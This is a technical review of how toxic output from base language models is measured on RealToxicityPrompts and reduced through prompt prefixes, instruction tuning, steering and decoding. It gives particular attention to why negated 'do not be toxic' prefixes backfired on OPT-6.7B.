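# Reducing toxic output from base language models with prompts, steering and decoding

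## Base models, toxic continuations and how they are measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. To make one, developers train a neural network on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions of each next piece of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, called the prompt, even if that text is an insult. The chatbots that most people use are base models that developers have trained further, on examples or ratings of good answers, to act as assistants. This further training is called instruction tuning.

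In this field, toxic text means rude, hateful or abusive text. Researchers have tried for years to reduce it in base models without further training, by adding words to the prompt, changing the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, or altering the probability of each possible next word. Judging their results requires knowing how a base model produces text and how toxic that text is without intervention.

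### From tokens to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gopher, the base model of 280 billion parameters that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe, has a vocabulary of 32,000. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all the tokens before it:

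$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

So the model has a single job, which is to put a probability on every token that could come next. The tokens so far pass through a stack of layers (Gopher has 80), and each layer computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every position in the text. From the last layer's activations the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

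$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The man at the counter was" and only three tokens can follow: "friendly" with a logit of 2, "rude" with 1 and "scum" with 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

Decoding turns the probabilities into text, and its settings affect how much toxic text appears. The logits are divided by the temperature, which flattens the probabilities if it is above 1 and sharpens them if it is below 1. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "scum" is excluded because "friendly" and "rude" have a combined probability of 0.91.

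A base model processes an instruction in the same way as any other text. The sentence "Do not insult anyone" adds a few tokens to the input, and its effect depends on what tended to follow such sentences in the training data. That might be a civil discussion or a comment thread so unpleasant that a moderator had to step in. Rae and colleagues note more generally that the training objective only approximates any particular goal, because the model learns to predict everything in a text and not just the parts that someone cares about. A base model can still behave as if it obeyed, as a by-product of prediction, if its training data contain enough requests followed by compliance.

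### Three points of access

The prompt is the easiest place to intervene. Adding a prefix, or words before the prompt, changes what the model conditions on and only requires a way to send text and receive text back. A commercial API provides enough access. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

Changing the activations requires much more access to the model. The experimenter has to read and overwrite numbers between layers while the model is computing, which in practice means having the weights and running the model on one's own machine. PPLM, an early method of this kind, uses a toxicity classifier to work out how to shift the activations at each step. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for the unaltered model.

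An intermediate option is to reweight the next-token probabilities, which requires the logits for the whole vocabulary at every step but nothing from deeper inside the model. The crudest version is a word filter, which sets the logit of any token that would complete a banned word to minus infinity. Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, and the share of innocuous prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell only from 48% to 43%, so a model can clearly be toxic without using banned words. More elaborate versions run a guide model alongside the main one. DExperts uses two, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) replicated it in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, and their replication took about ten times as long per continuation as GPT-2 alone.

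All these interventions leave the main model's weights as they were.

### The benchmark

Much of the work on toxic continuations relies on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues released. They took sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Because toxic sentences are fairly rare on the web, the researchers sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, about 100,000 in all. They cut every sentence in half, kept the first half as a prompt, and scored the two halves separately. The prompts average just under 12 tokens. The 21,744 prompts that score 0.5 or more count as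 toxic, and the other 77,272 count as non-toxic.

About half of the full sentences scored as toxic, but only 22% of the prompts did, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole. The non-toxic prompts look innocuous, but they are not a representative sample of ordinary writing, and a model that accurately predicts web text should continue some of them with toxic text.

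The researchers also flagged 1,225 prompts as "challenging". For each of these, all five of the models they tested without detoxification had produced at least one continuation with a score of about 0.9. Many of the prompts are themselves toxic. The innocuous ones tend to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off inside a stock phrase, such as "full of". Some later papers test only on this subset, as *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) does with GPT-2 Medium, GPT-J and Mistral 7B. Scores should be higher there than on the full dataset, since the subset consists of known failures.

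In the standard test, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. Perspective API then scores each continuation without its prompt. The scores are a rough guide. When three of the researchers judged 100 texts by GPT-2, they agreed with Perspective API 80% of the time, compared with 88% for human-written documents. Perspective API is also known to overrate the toxicity of some dialects and of text that mentions minorities.

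### From scores to measures

There are several ways to boil 25 scores per prompt down to one number, and they can give very different impressions of the same model. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, write out the usual three. Let $s_{p,k}$ be the score of continuation $k$ of prompt $p$, with $K$ continuations for each of $N$ prompts. Then

$$\text{mean toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}s_{p,k}\qquad\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\max_{k}s_{p,k}$$

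and toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Here are two invented prompts with four continuations each:

| Invented prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Mean | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The new neighbour turned out to be" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | yes |
| "When the rain stopped, we" | 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | no |

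Mean toxicity is (0.25 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.175. Expected maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.45. Toxicity probability is 1/2, or 50%, although only one continuation in eight is toxic.

Real data show the same gap. Surana and colleagues sampled one continuation per prompt from GPT-2 small and found that 4.2% were toxic. For the same model and non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 48% over 25 continuations. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk, 25 tries would produce at least one toxic continuation about 66% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that some prompts are much more likely than others to produce toxic text, though the two teams also scored their texts years apart, which makes the comparison less reliable.

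The number of continuations matters just as much for the expected maximum. With no prompt, GPT-2 reaches 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. HELM, a widely used Stanford benchmark suite, runs RealToxicityPrompts with five continuations at temperature 0.9. HELM's results are not directly comparable with the original ones, according to AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a Stanford catalogue entry for the benchmark.

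Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw has retrained the classifier from time to time without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts in February 2023, and the number classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring the same text also lowered one detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity from the published 0.332 to 0.236. A newer method can therefore look better than an older one just because it was scored later. Comparisons are safe within a single experiment, where the same classifier scores the output with and without the intervention.

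Rescoring with the Perspective API will be possible only until December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of the service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) release its scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed record and judge that no available classifier meets their requirements for a successor. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and uses the same concept of toxicity.

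Low toxicity alone is also cheap to achieve, since a model that writes gibberish or nothing at all would score almost perfectly. Researchers therefore report perplexity as well, a measure of how surprising a text of $n$ tokens is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives each token of a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower is better. Researchers can measure the altered model's perplexity on human writing or a separate model's perplexity on the altered model's output, and the two numbers mean different things. Gehman and colleagues used the first method. GPT-2's perplexity on web text rose slightly, from 18.04 to 19.00, after they boosted the logits of non-toxic tokens. Other papers give a ratio. *CircuitSteer* (2026) divides the altered model's perplexity by the original's,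 so 1.0 means no damage.

### How toxic base models are

Gehman and colleagues tested five set-ups. Three were GPT-1 and GPT-2, small models with roughly 120 million parameters each, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The other two used CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes a code for the type of text to generate, here either web pages or Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
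|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

GPT-3 is about 1,400 times the size of GPT-2, but their toxicity scores are almost the same. Their similar training data probably explains their toxicity better than their size does.

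Base models produce toxic text even without a prompt. Given only the marker that opens a text, all five models reached an expected maximum toxicity above 0.5 within 100 continuations, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. For GPT-2, a batch of 25 unprompted continuations had a 33% chance of containing a toxic one. CTRL with its Wikipedia code was clearly the least toxic of the five without a prompt, but a few words of context made it nearly as toxic as the rest.

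Larger models respond more strongly to the toxicity of a prompt. Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million parameters up to Gopher's 280 billion, on the same dataset and for the same number of tokens, so that size was the main difference between them. They gave each model a tenth of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each prompt. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and the increase was steeper for larger models, with little further change beyond 7.1 billion parameters. The continuations were nearly always less toxic than their prompts.

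In one of their examples, the prompt accuses a politician of racism and sexism and has a toxicity score of 0.86. The 44-million-parameter model continued it with a muddled campaign story that scored 0.10, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model added more accusations and scored 0.59. Small models may produce less toxic continuations of such prompts because they are worse at following the prompt, including its insults.

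Larger base models follow the prompt more closely, whether it is toxic or not, but the summary measures hide this by averaging over mixed prompts. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity is 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for Gopher. On non-toxic prompts it is 0.43, 0.47 and 0.43, and without a prompt it falls slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33. Larger models are therefore not simply more toxic. Their closer adherence to the prompt is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control a model that way, but it also means that adding words about abuse can make the output more toxic.

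Later base models only partly match these earlier findings. Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on prompts of about 400 tokens in 17 languages. The toxicity of the continuation correlated with that of the prompt at 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for models trained to follow instructions, and 0.49 for those trained further on human or AI preferences. In the Pythia family, where again only size varies, mean toxicity on English prompts did rise with size, up to about 2.8 billion parameters.

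### What instruction tuning achieves

Any method that leaves out instruction tuning needs to be compared with it. The cleanest measurements of how instruction tuning affects toxicity come from *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), which tested base models beside instruction-tuned versions from the same developers. It used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from its most severely toxic end, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. Each model generated one continuation of up to 50 tokens for each prompt, at temperature 0.

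| Model | All prompts: base | All prompts: tuned | Severe prompts: base | Severe prompts: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 10.4% | 1.1% |

The figures are shares of toxic outputs. They are low compared with those of Gehman and colleagues because each prompt was tried once instead of 25 times, and because this classifier detects hate speech against groups, not rudeness in general. The relevant comparison is within each row. Over all prompts, tuning reduced toxic outputs by about a third for Llama 2, nearly half for Llama 3.1 and about nine tenths for Gemma 2. On the random prompts, Llama 2 got slightly worse, from 2.2% to 2.8%.

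Further training can also undo the gain. Hawkins and colleagues trained the tuned models a little more on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. Gemma 2's rate rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, close to the base model's.

The effect of tuning on toxicity depends heavily on the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports, using Perspective API scores, that tuning took Llama 3.1 8B from 20.3% to 2.6% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic ones. Mistral 7B fell from 21.7% to 4.7% and from 99.5% to 79.3%. Expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.84 to 0.56 for Llama and from 0.86 to 0.66 for Mistral. The percentages cannot be average toxicity scores, as the paper describes them, because the 98.8% for base Llama on toxic prompts would exceed the maximum of 0.84.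 They make more sense as toxicity probabilities.

Instruction-tuned models also produce a good deal of toxic text when given prompts designed to provoke it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four such models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that disparage minorities without using slurs. Between 34% and 40% of the responses were toxic.

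## Telling a base model not to be toxic: the OPT-6.7B experiment

The simplest substitute for instruction tuning is to write the instruction into the prompt and see whether a base model continues the text accordingly. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) tried this in *PREADD* on OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter base model that Meta released in 2022. They included the plain instruction as a baseline for their own method, which describes toxicity to the model and subtracts the effect. It did worse than no instruction.

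### Set-up and results

Pei and colleagues tested OPT-6.7B on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and, separately, on the 1,000 most toxic ones. The model continued each prompt for 32 tokens, sampling from its full next-token distribution, and Perspective API scored only the continuation. They report mean toxicity rather than expected maximum toxicity.

The negative instruction describes the text to come. It starts with "The following text does not perpetuate negative stereotypes", adds that the text "is not threatening or sexually explicit", and ends with "and does not contain profane language". For a base model, a description is arguably a fairer test than an order such as "Do not swear", which would be the more obvious choice for a chatbot. Base models learn from documents, and documents sometimes open with a description of themselves.

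The researchers also tested for gender bias, using sentences about 40 occupations from the WinoBias dataset. They cut each sentence just before a pronoun, so a prompt might be "The lawyer called the mechanic and then thanked", and compared the probabilities of a female and a male pronoun. They measured bias as the distance between the probability of a female pronoun and 0.5, averaged over the occupations. The instruction for this test was "The following text does not exhibit gender stereotypes." An appendix repeats part of the work on GPT-J-6B, another open base model of about the same size.

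| Model and test | No prefix | Negative instruction | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, toxicity, random prompts | 0.152 | 0.200 | +32% |
| OPT-6.7B, toxicity, most toxic prompts | 0.375 | 0.441 | +18% |
| GPT-J-6B, toxicity, most toxic prompts | 0.301 | 0.332 | +10% |
| OPT-6.7B, gender bias | 0.201 | 0.254 | +26% |
| GPT-J-6B, gender bias | 0.252 | 0.219 | −13% |

Toxicity rose in all three comparisons. The paper reports significance tests for its own method against each alternative, but none for the instruction against the plain model. On the toxic prompts, one version of PREADD scored 0.049 below the plain model, and a gap of that size would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100,000. The instruction raised the score by 0.066 on the same prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The text became only slightly less fluent. Its perplexity, as measured by GPT-3, rose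 from 49.9 to 54.3 on random prompts and from 62.9 to 66.3 on toxic ones.

The gender result is less certain, because the same instruction that raised OPT's bias lowered GPT-J's. The breakdown by occupation also shows that OPT shifted towards "he" in general rather than simply becoming more stereotyped. The probability of a female pronoun dropped for 35 of the 40 occupations, including nurses (from 0.805 to 0.772) and housekeepers (from 0.829 to 0.784), where a drop means less stereotyping. Most of the 40 occupations already leaned male, so the shift moved the average probability further from 0.5, from 0.37 to 0.30.

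OPT-6.7B does respond to prefixes. In a third test, Pei and colleagues gave it the openings of film reviews and asked for a continuation of the opposite sentiment. A prefix that announced "a very positive sentiment" raised the share of positive continuations of negative reviews from 14% to 37%, and the corresponding negative-sentiment prefix raised the share of negative continuations of positive reviews from 17% to 31%. These affirmative descriptions moved the text modestly in the intended direction, unlike the prefixes that said what to avoid, which backfired.

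These results come from only one wording per task. Another wording might have done better or worse, and the paper warns that results with prompts can depend on the exact words. OPT is also an old model, and some newer base models do become less toxic when prompted to. The result is still worth explaining, because the possible explanations lead to different advice about what to write instead.

### Losing the "not"

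Perhaps the negation barely affects the model, which continues as if the prefix had announced toxic text. Kassner and Schütze (2019) found early evidence for this in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They gave five models fill-in-the-blank questions and negated versions of the same questions. BERT-large, a Google model that predicts missing words, ranked "fly" first for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", with a slightly higher probability for the negated version. On most sets of questions, the rankings of possible answers before and after negation had a correlation above 0.85.

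Negation did have some effect, though, as BERT-large kept its top answer for only 45% and 54% of the questions in the two largest sets. Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text, so they trained a smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised about 90% of them but got only 20% right on facts held back from training. It did just as badly on unseen positive sentences, so the failure may have as much to do with generalising from a small corpus as with the word "not". After training on sentences labelled true or false, the model classified every test sentence correctly.

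Those models are older than OPT, and most of them fill gaps instead of writing from left to right. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested the OPT family, including the 6.7-billion-parameter version, along with GPT-3. For each of nine standard tasks in which a model chooses between possible answers, they wrote an opposite instruction that made the originally wrong answer correct, such as asking for an "inappropriate ending" to a sentence instead of an appropriate one.

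Averaged over the two instructions, the models scored about 50%. A model that ignores the instruction would score exactly 50%. For example, if it picks the sensible ending 80% of the time under both instructions, it scores 80% on the original and 20% on the opposite. Because larger models were better at the original task, they did worse on the opposite instructions. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern. Three 13-year-olds who did some of the same tasks scored about 31 percentage points higher on average than the best model.

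Jang and colleagues' experiment only loosely matches the toxicity experiment. They reversed their instructions with words like "incorrect" and "unnatural" rather than "not", and they asked for deliberately wrong answers, which few web pages contain. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), a later study, concludes that training method and prompting method, as well as model size, affect how well a model handles negation.

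The gender figures for OPT-6.7B allow a more direct check. PREADD gives each word a probability proportional to the square of its plain probability divided by its probability under the affirmative prefix, "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." With the published figures for the plain model and for PREADD, one can therefore work backwards to the effect of the affirmative prefix. In terms of the odds of a female pronoun against a male one:

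$$\text{odds}_{\text{affirmative}}=\frac{(\text{odds}_{\text{plain}})^2}{\text{odds}_{\text{PREADD}}}$$

The plain probability of 0.276 corresponds to odds of 0.381, and PREADD's 0.514 corresponds to odds of 1.058. The affirmative prefix must then have odds of about 0.137, or a probability of 0.12. The measured probability under the negative instruction is 0.11.

| Occupation | No prefix | "exhibits gender stereotypes" (worked out) | "does not exhibit gender stereotypes" (measured) |
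|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Janitor | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lawyer | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Writer | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Nurse | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Receptionist | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Over all 40 occupations, the two prefixes differ by about 0.02 on average, while the negative instruction moved the plain model's figure by about 0.07. The calculation is approximate because each published figure is an average over several sentences, but "does not" seems to have made very little difference to OPT-6.7B on this task. The same calculation does not work for toxicity, where a continuation is a chain of 32 choices. If the negations had no effect there, however, the instruction would amount to an announcement of threats and swearing.

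### What a disclaimer implies

A model could also process the "not" correctly and still become more toxic. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) made this argument in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* to explain why their method, a forerunner of PREADD, avoids negated prefixes. They argue that there is only a point in writing "The following text is not racist" if the text could be mistaken for racist, or at least has something to do with racism, so a model that predicts text well should shift towards such topics after this prefix.

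Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 5% of documents are toxic, and that a disclaimer of this kind is twice as common before toxic documents as before harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a document with the disclaimer is toxic is

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{disclaimer})=\frac{2\times 0.05}{2\times 0.05+1\times 0.95}\approx 0.095$$

The disclaimer nearly doubles the risk of toxicity, even though it is true of more than 90% of the documents that carry it. A much smaller real ratio could still explain the results on OPT-6.7B. If we treat mean toxicity as a rough probability, the negative instruction multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 1.4 on random prompts and 1.3 on toxic ones.

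One of the sample texts in *PREADD* fits this account rather well. The prompt is an obscene complaint about a jacket and the people who bought it. With the negative instruction, OPT-6.7B generates a continuation that addresses the buyers directly, clarifies that the complaint is not about "singaporeans in general", and then insults someone. This is only one example, and the researchers picked it to show their own method favorably, but it does read like text that needs a disclaimer.

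A shift in topic might also raise the scores without making the text more abusive, since Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. Human readers compared 400 continuations by the plain model with 400 by PREADD but judged none written under the negative instruction, so it is unknown how much of the increase they would have recognised as toxic.

If disclaimers are the problem, a positively worded prefix might have the same drawback, because people seldom remark on a text's politeness unless it is in question. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested both positive and negative prefixes in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. To get a base model to write its own non-toxic training data, they had a 1.3-billion-parameter model generate 100,000 texts after each of several prefixes, with no other prompt.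 The negative prefix was "The following text does not contain rude, disrespectful, and unreasonable languages". The positive one described the text as containing "kind, respectful, and reasonable languages".

| Prefix | Mean toxicity of the texts | Share of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 2.2% |
| Negative | 0.18 | 6.6% |
| Positive | 0.18 | 5.5% |
| Positive, written twice | 0.12 | 3.3% |
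| Positive, as question and answer | 0.16 | 4.8% |
| Positive, as question and answer, written twice | 0.10 | 2.2% |

The negative prefix tripled the share of toxic texts. The positive prefix raised it by most of that amount, even though it contains no negation and doesn't mention rudeness, so the model's poor handling of "not" cannot explain the effect. Schick and colleagues' reasoning about disclaimers could explain it, if that reasoning extends to any comment on how polite a text is. Writing the positive prefix twice reduced the share, for unclear reasons, and doing so in question-and-answer form returned it to the level with no prefix. The published sample for that version repeats itself about dots on presentation slides, so some of the improvement may come from text with too little content to be toxic.

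Wang and colleagues then kept the least toxic half of each set and trained the model further on it. Both halves had a mean toxicity of 0.07, but the trained models differed. On RealToxicityPrompts, the original model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.57. Training on texts from the positive prefix reduced it to 0.48, and training on texts from the negative prefix raised it to 0.59. Training on texts that the model had written without any prefix reduced it to 0.44. Their explanation is that texts written after a hand-made prefix tend to stay on its topic, which here is close to toxicity. They recommend positive wording over negation, although using no prefix reduced toxicity more than the positive prefix did.

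### Naming the thing

The last explanation is that mentioning something makes it more likely to appear, whatever the sentence says about it. This is well established for individual words. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) placed short contexts before factual questions and measured how likely models were to answer with words from the context. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, became more likely as the answer. Such words usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models, four of them base models. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models and found that whole sentences in the prompt also become more likely, and that the effect is weaker in larger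 models.

Copying of this sort cannot fully explain OPT-6.7B's behavior. The instruction contains the words "profane" and "stereotypes" but no actual profanity or stereotypes, and a continuation containing the word "profane" would hardly raise its Perspective API toxicity score. The word would have to activate the concept of profanity, which would then make actual swear words more likely.

Some evidence suggests that forbidden ideas stay active inside a model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then compared prompts that forbade the concept, mentioned it normally or left it out. The classifiers estimated how likely the concept was to be present, on a scale from 0 to 1. When activations were averaged over the whole prompt, this estimate was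 up to 0.63 higher for prompts that forbade the concept than for prompts that left it out. At the last token, the gap peaked at 0.28 in the third layer and shrank in deeper layers, whereas a normal mention stayed easy to detect. So the prohibition weakened the concept without removing it, and did not make it stronger than a normal mention did.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, measured output probabilities instead, in nine models, including OPT-2.7B, a smaller version of OPT-6.7B. Their prompts name a topic, add "do not mention" and a word, and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was most probable immediately after the instruction, and OPT-2.7B showed one of the stronger and longer-lasting effects. But the baseline is the same prompt with the longest stretch of text in between, not a prompt without the instruction. The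 result therefore shows that the influence of a mention fades with distance, which would presumably also be true of "do mention", but it does not establish that the prohibition itself made the word more likely.

The most detailed study of the question compares each prompt with and without the prohibition. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, wrote 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "The capital of France is", and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use that answer. The figures here come from the revised version, for which Rana reran all the experiments after correcting errors in the first. Each prompt has a starting probability, which is the chance of the forbidden word when nothing forbids it. With 16 attempts per prompt, the model broke the rule in 5% of cases where the starting probability was below 0.2 and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. A fitted curve summarises the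 relationship, with $P_0$ as the starting probability and $\sigma$ as the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

$$P(\text{violation})=\sigma(-2.95+2.76\,P_0)$$

According to the curve, the instruction failed about 5% of the time for words the model would otherwise almost never produce, and about 45% of the time for words it would almost certainly produce. So it worked more often than not, even against the most obvious answers, though individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

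Among prompts where the forbidden word had a starting probability of at least 0.8, Rana found that the instruction lowered that probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied and by only 0.19 when it did not. Part of this gap is true by definition, since a failure requires the word to remain likely. The model's provisional predictions, which Rana read off after each of its 28 layers, are more informative. The forbidden word becomes likely only in the last six layers, and its probability then falls again before the end if the model complies but keeps rising if the model fails. Replacing the activations in these late layers with those from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability in successful cases, by up to 0.38, so the late layers do carry the suppression.

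The instruction made the forbidden word more likely, an effect called priming, in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it clearly reduced the word's probability but not by enough, and in the remaining third it changed the probability little. Priming was typical only when the word had been unlikely to begin with. Failures were rare in those cases, but when they happened, the instruction had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average.

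The Qwen model was instruction-tuned and was avoiding single words, so the result applies to base models and toxicity only by analogy. One guess is that mentioning forbidden content pushes both kinds of model towards it, and that instruction tuning adds most of the late suppression that usually outweighs this push. OPT-6.7B would then have little to counter the push. However, nobody has shown this for OPT, and some of the suppression in Qwen might predate its instruction tuning.

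Rana suggests that the instruction describe what is wanted instead of naming the forbidden word, but did not test this. Wang and colleagues' result with their positive prefix is discouraging for base models, because the prefix named nothing rude and still more than doubled the share of toxic texts.

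## Polite requests and example conversations in larger base models

Wang and colleagues' positive prefix backfired on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger base models respond better to positive prompts, though not always. A one-line request for politeness helped three out of four models. Example conversations with a polite assistant helped more consistently, mainly in large models. However, most of the prompts with examples also contain some kind of request, so it is hard to tell how much the examples help on their own.

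### A one-line request

LLaMA is a family of base models from Meta with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) ran each model on the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, once with the prompts unchanged and once with each prompt preceded by "Complete the following sentence in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner:". They scored the continuations with Perspective API.

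| Model | Mean toxicity, no request | Mean toxicity, polite request | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.106 | 0.081 | −24% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.104 | 0.095 | −9% |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.107 | 0.087 | −19% |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.128 | 0.141 | +10% |

With this many prompts, chance is unlikely to explain any of the changes. Touvron and colleagues report no significance tests, but even in the worst case, where every score is either 0 or 1, the standard error of each mean would be only about 0.001, compared with a rise of 0.013 at 65B.

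However, a large sample of prompts does not make up for testing only one wording of the request. Another wording might have lowered the 65B model's toxicity, or raised the 7B model's. There is also no neutral control, such as "Complete the following sentence:" without the adjectives, so part of the change at each size may come from presenting the prompt as an exercise rather than from politeness.

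The models also used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which makes the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose that only two words can follow a prompt, an insult with a probability of 40% and a harmless word with 60%. Greedy decoding always picks the harmless word, so a request that cut the insult's probability to 5% would seem to do nothing, while one that raised it from 49% to 51% would seem to turn a safe prompt into a toxic one. The published means could therefore understate or overstate how much the request changes the risk under random sampling, which the standard test uses.

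Touvron and colleagues observe that toxicity increases with model size, especially with the polite request. Nearly all of that trend comes from the largest model, since the other three are within 0.003 of one another without the request. The 33B and 65B models were both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the amount of training text does not explain the jump between them. The 65B model is also not obviously too weak to follow the request, since the same paper notes that it can follow basic instructions without tuning. Perhaps a better predictor also infers from the request for politeness that the sentence is a touchy one, much as Schick and colleagues argued about disclaimers, but this is only a guess.

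### Fourteen polite conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a far longer prompt of about 4,600 words. It consists of fourteen invented conversations between a human and an AI assistant, which two of the Anthropic researchers wrote before they had built any of their tests. The assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations includes a harmful request, so the assistant never refuses one.

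They tried it on base models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They sampled continuations with the standard settings but scored them with an open classifier, whose scores for the prompts correlated at 0.83 with Perspective API's.

Without the conversations, mean toxicity rose steadily with model size on both kinds of prompt. With them, it was clearly lower on non-toxic prompts, but on toxic prompts the larger reduction appeared only from about 12 billion parameters. The conversations raised expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts in the smaller models and lowered it only in the larger ones. They therefore helped the largest models most, whereas the polite request made only the largest LLaMA worse.

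The scores of individual continuations form two clusters, a big harmless one near 0 and a smaller toxic one near 1. In the largest model, the example conversations moved continuations from the toxic cluster to the harmless one, so the lower mean reflects fewer toxic continuations and not just slightly milder ones.

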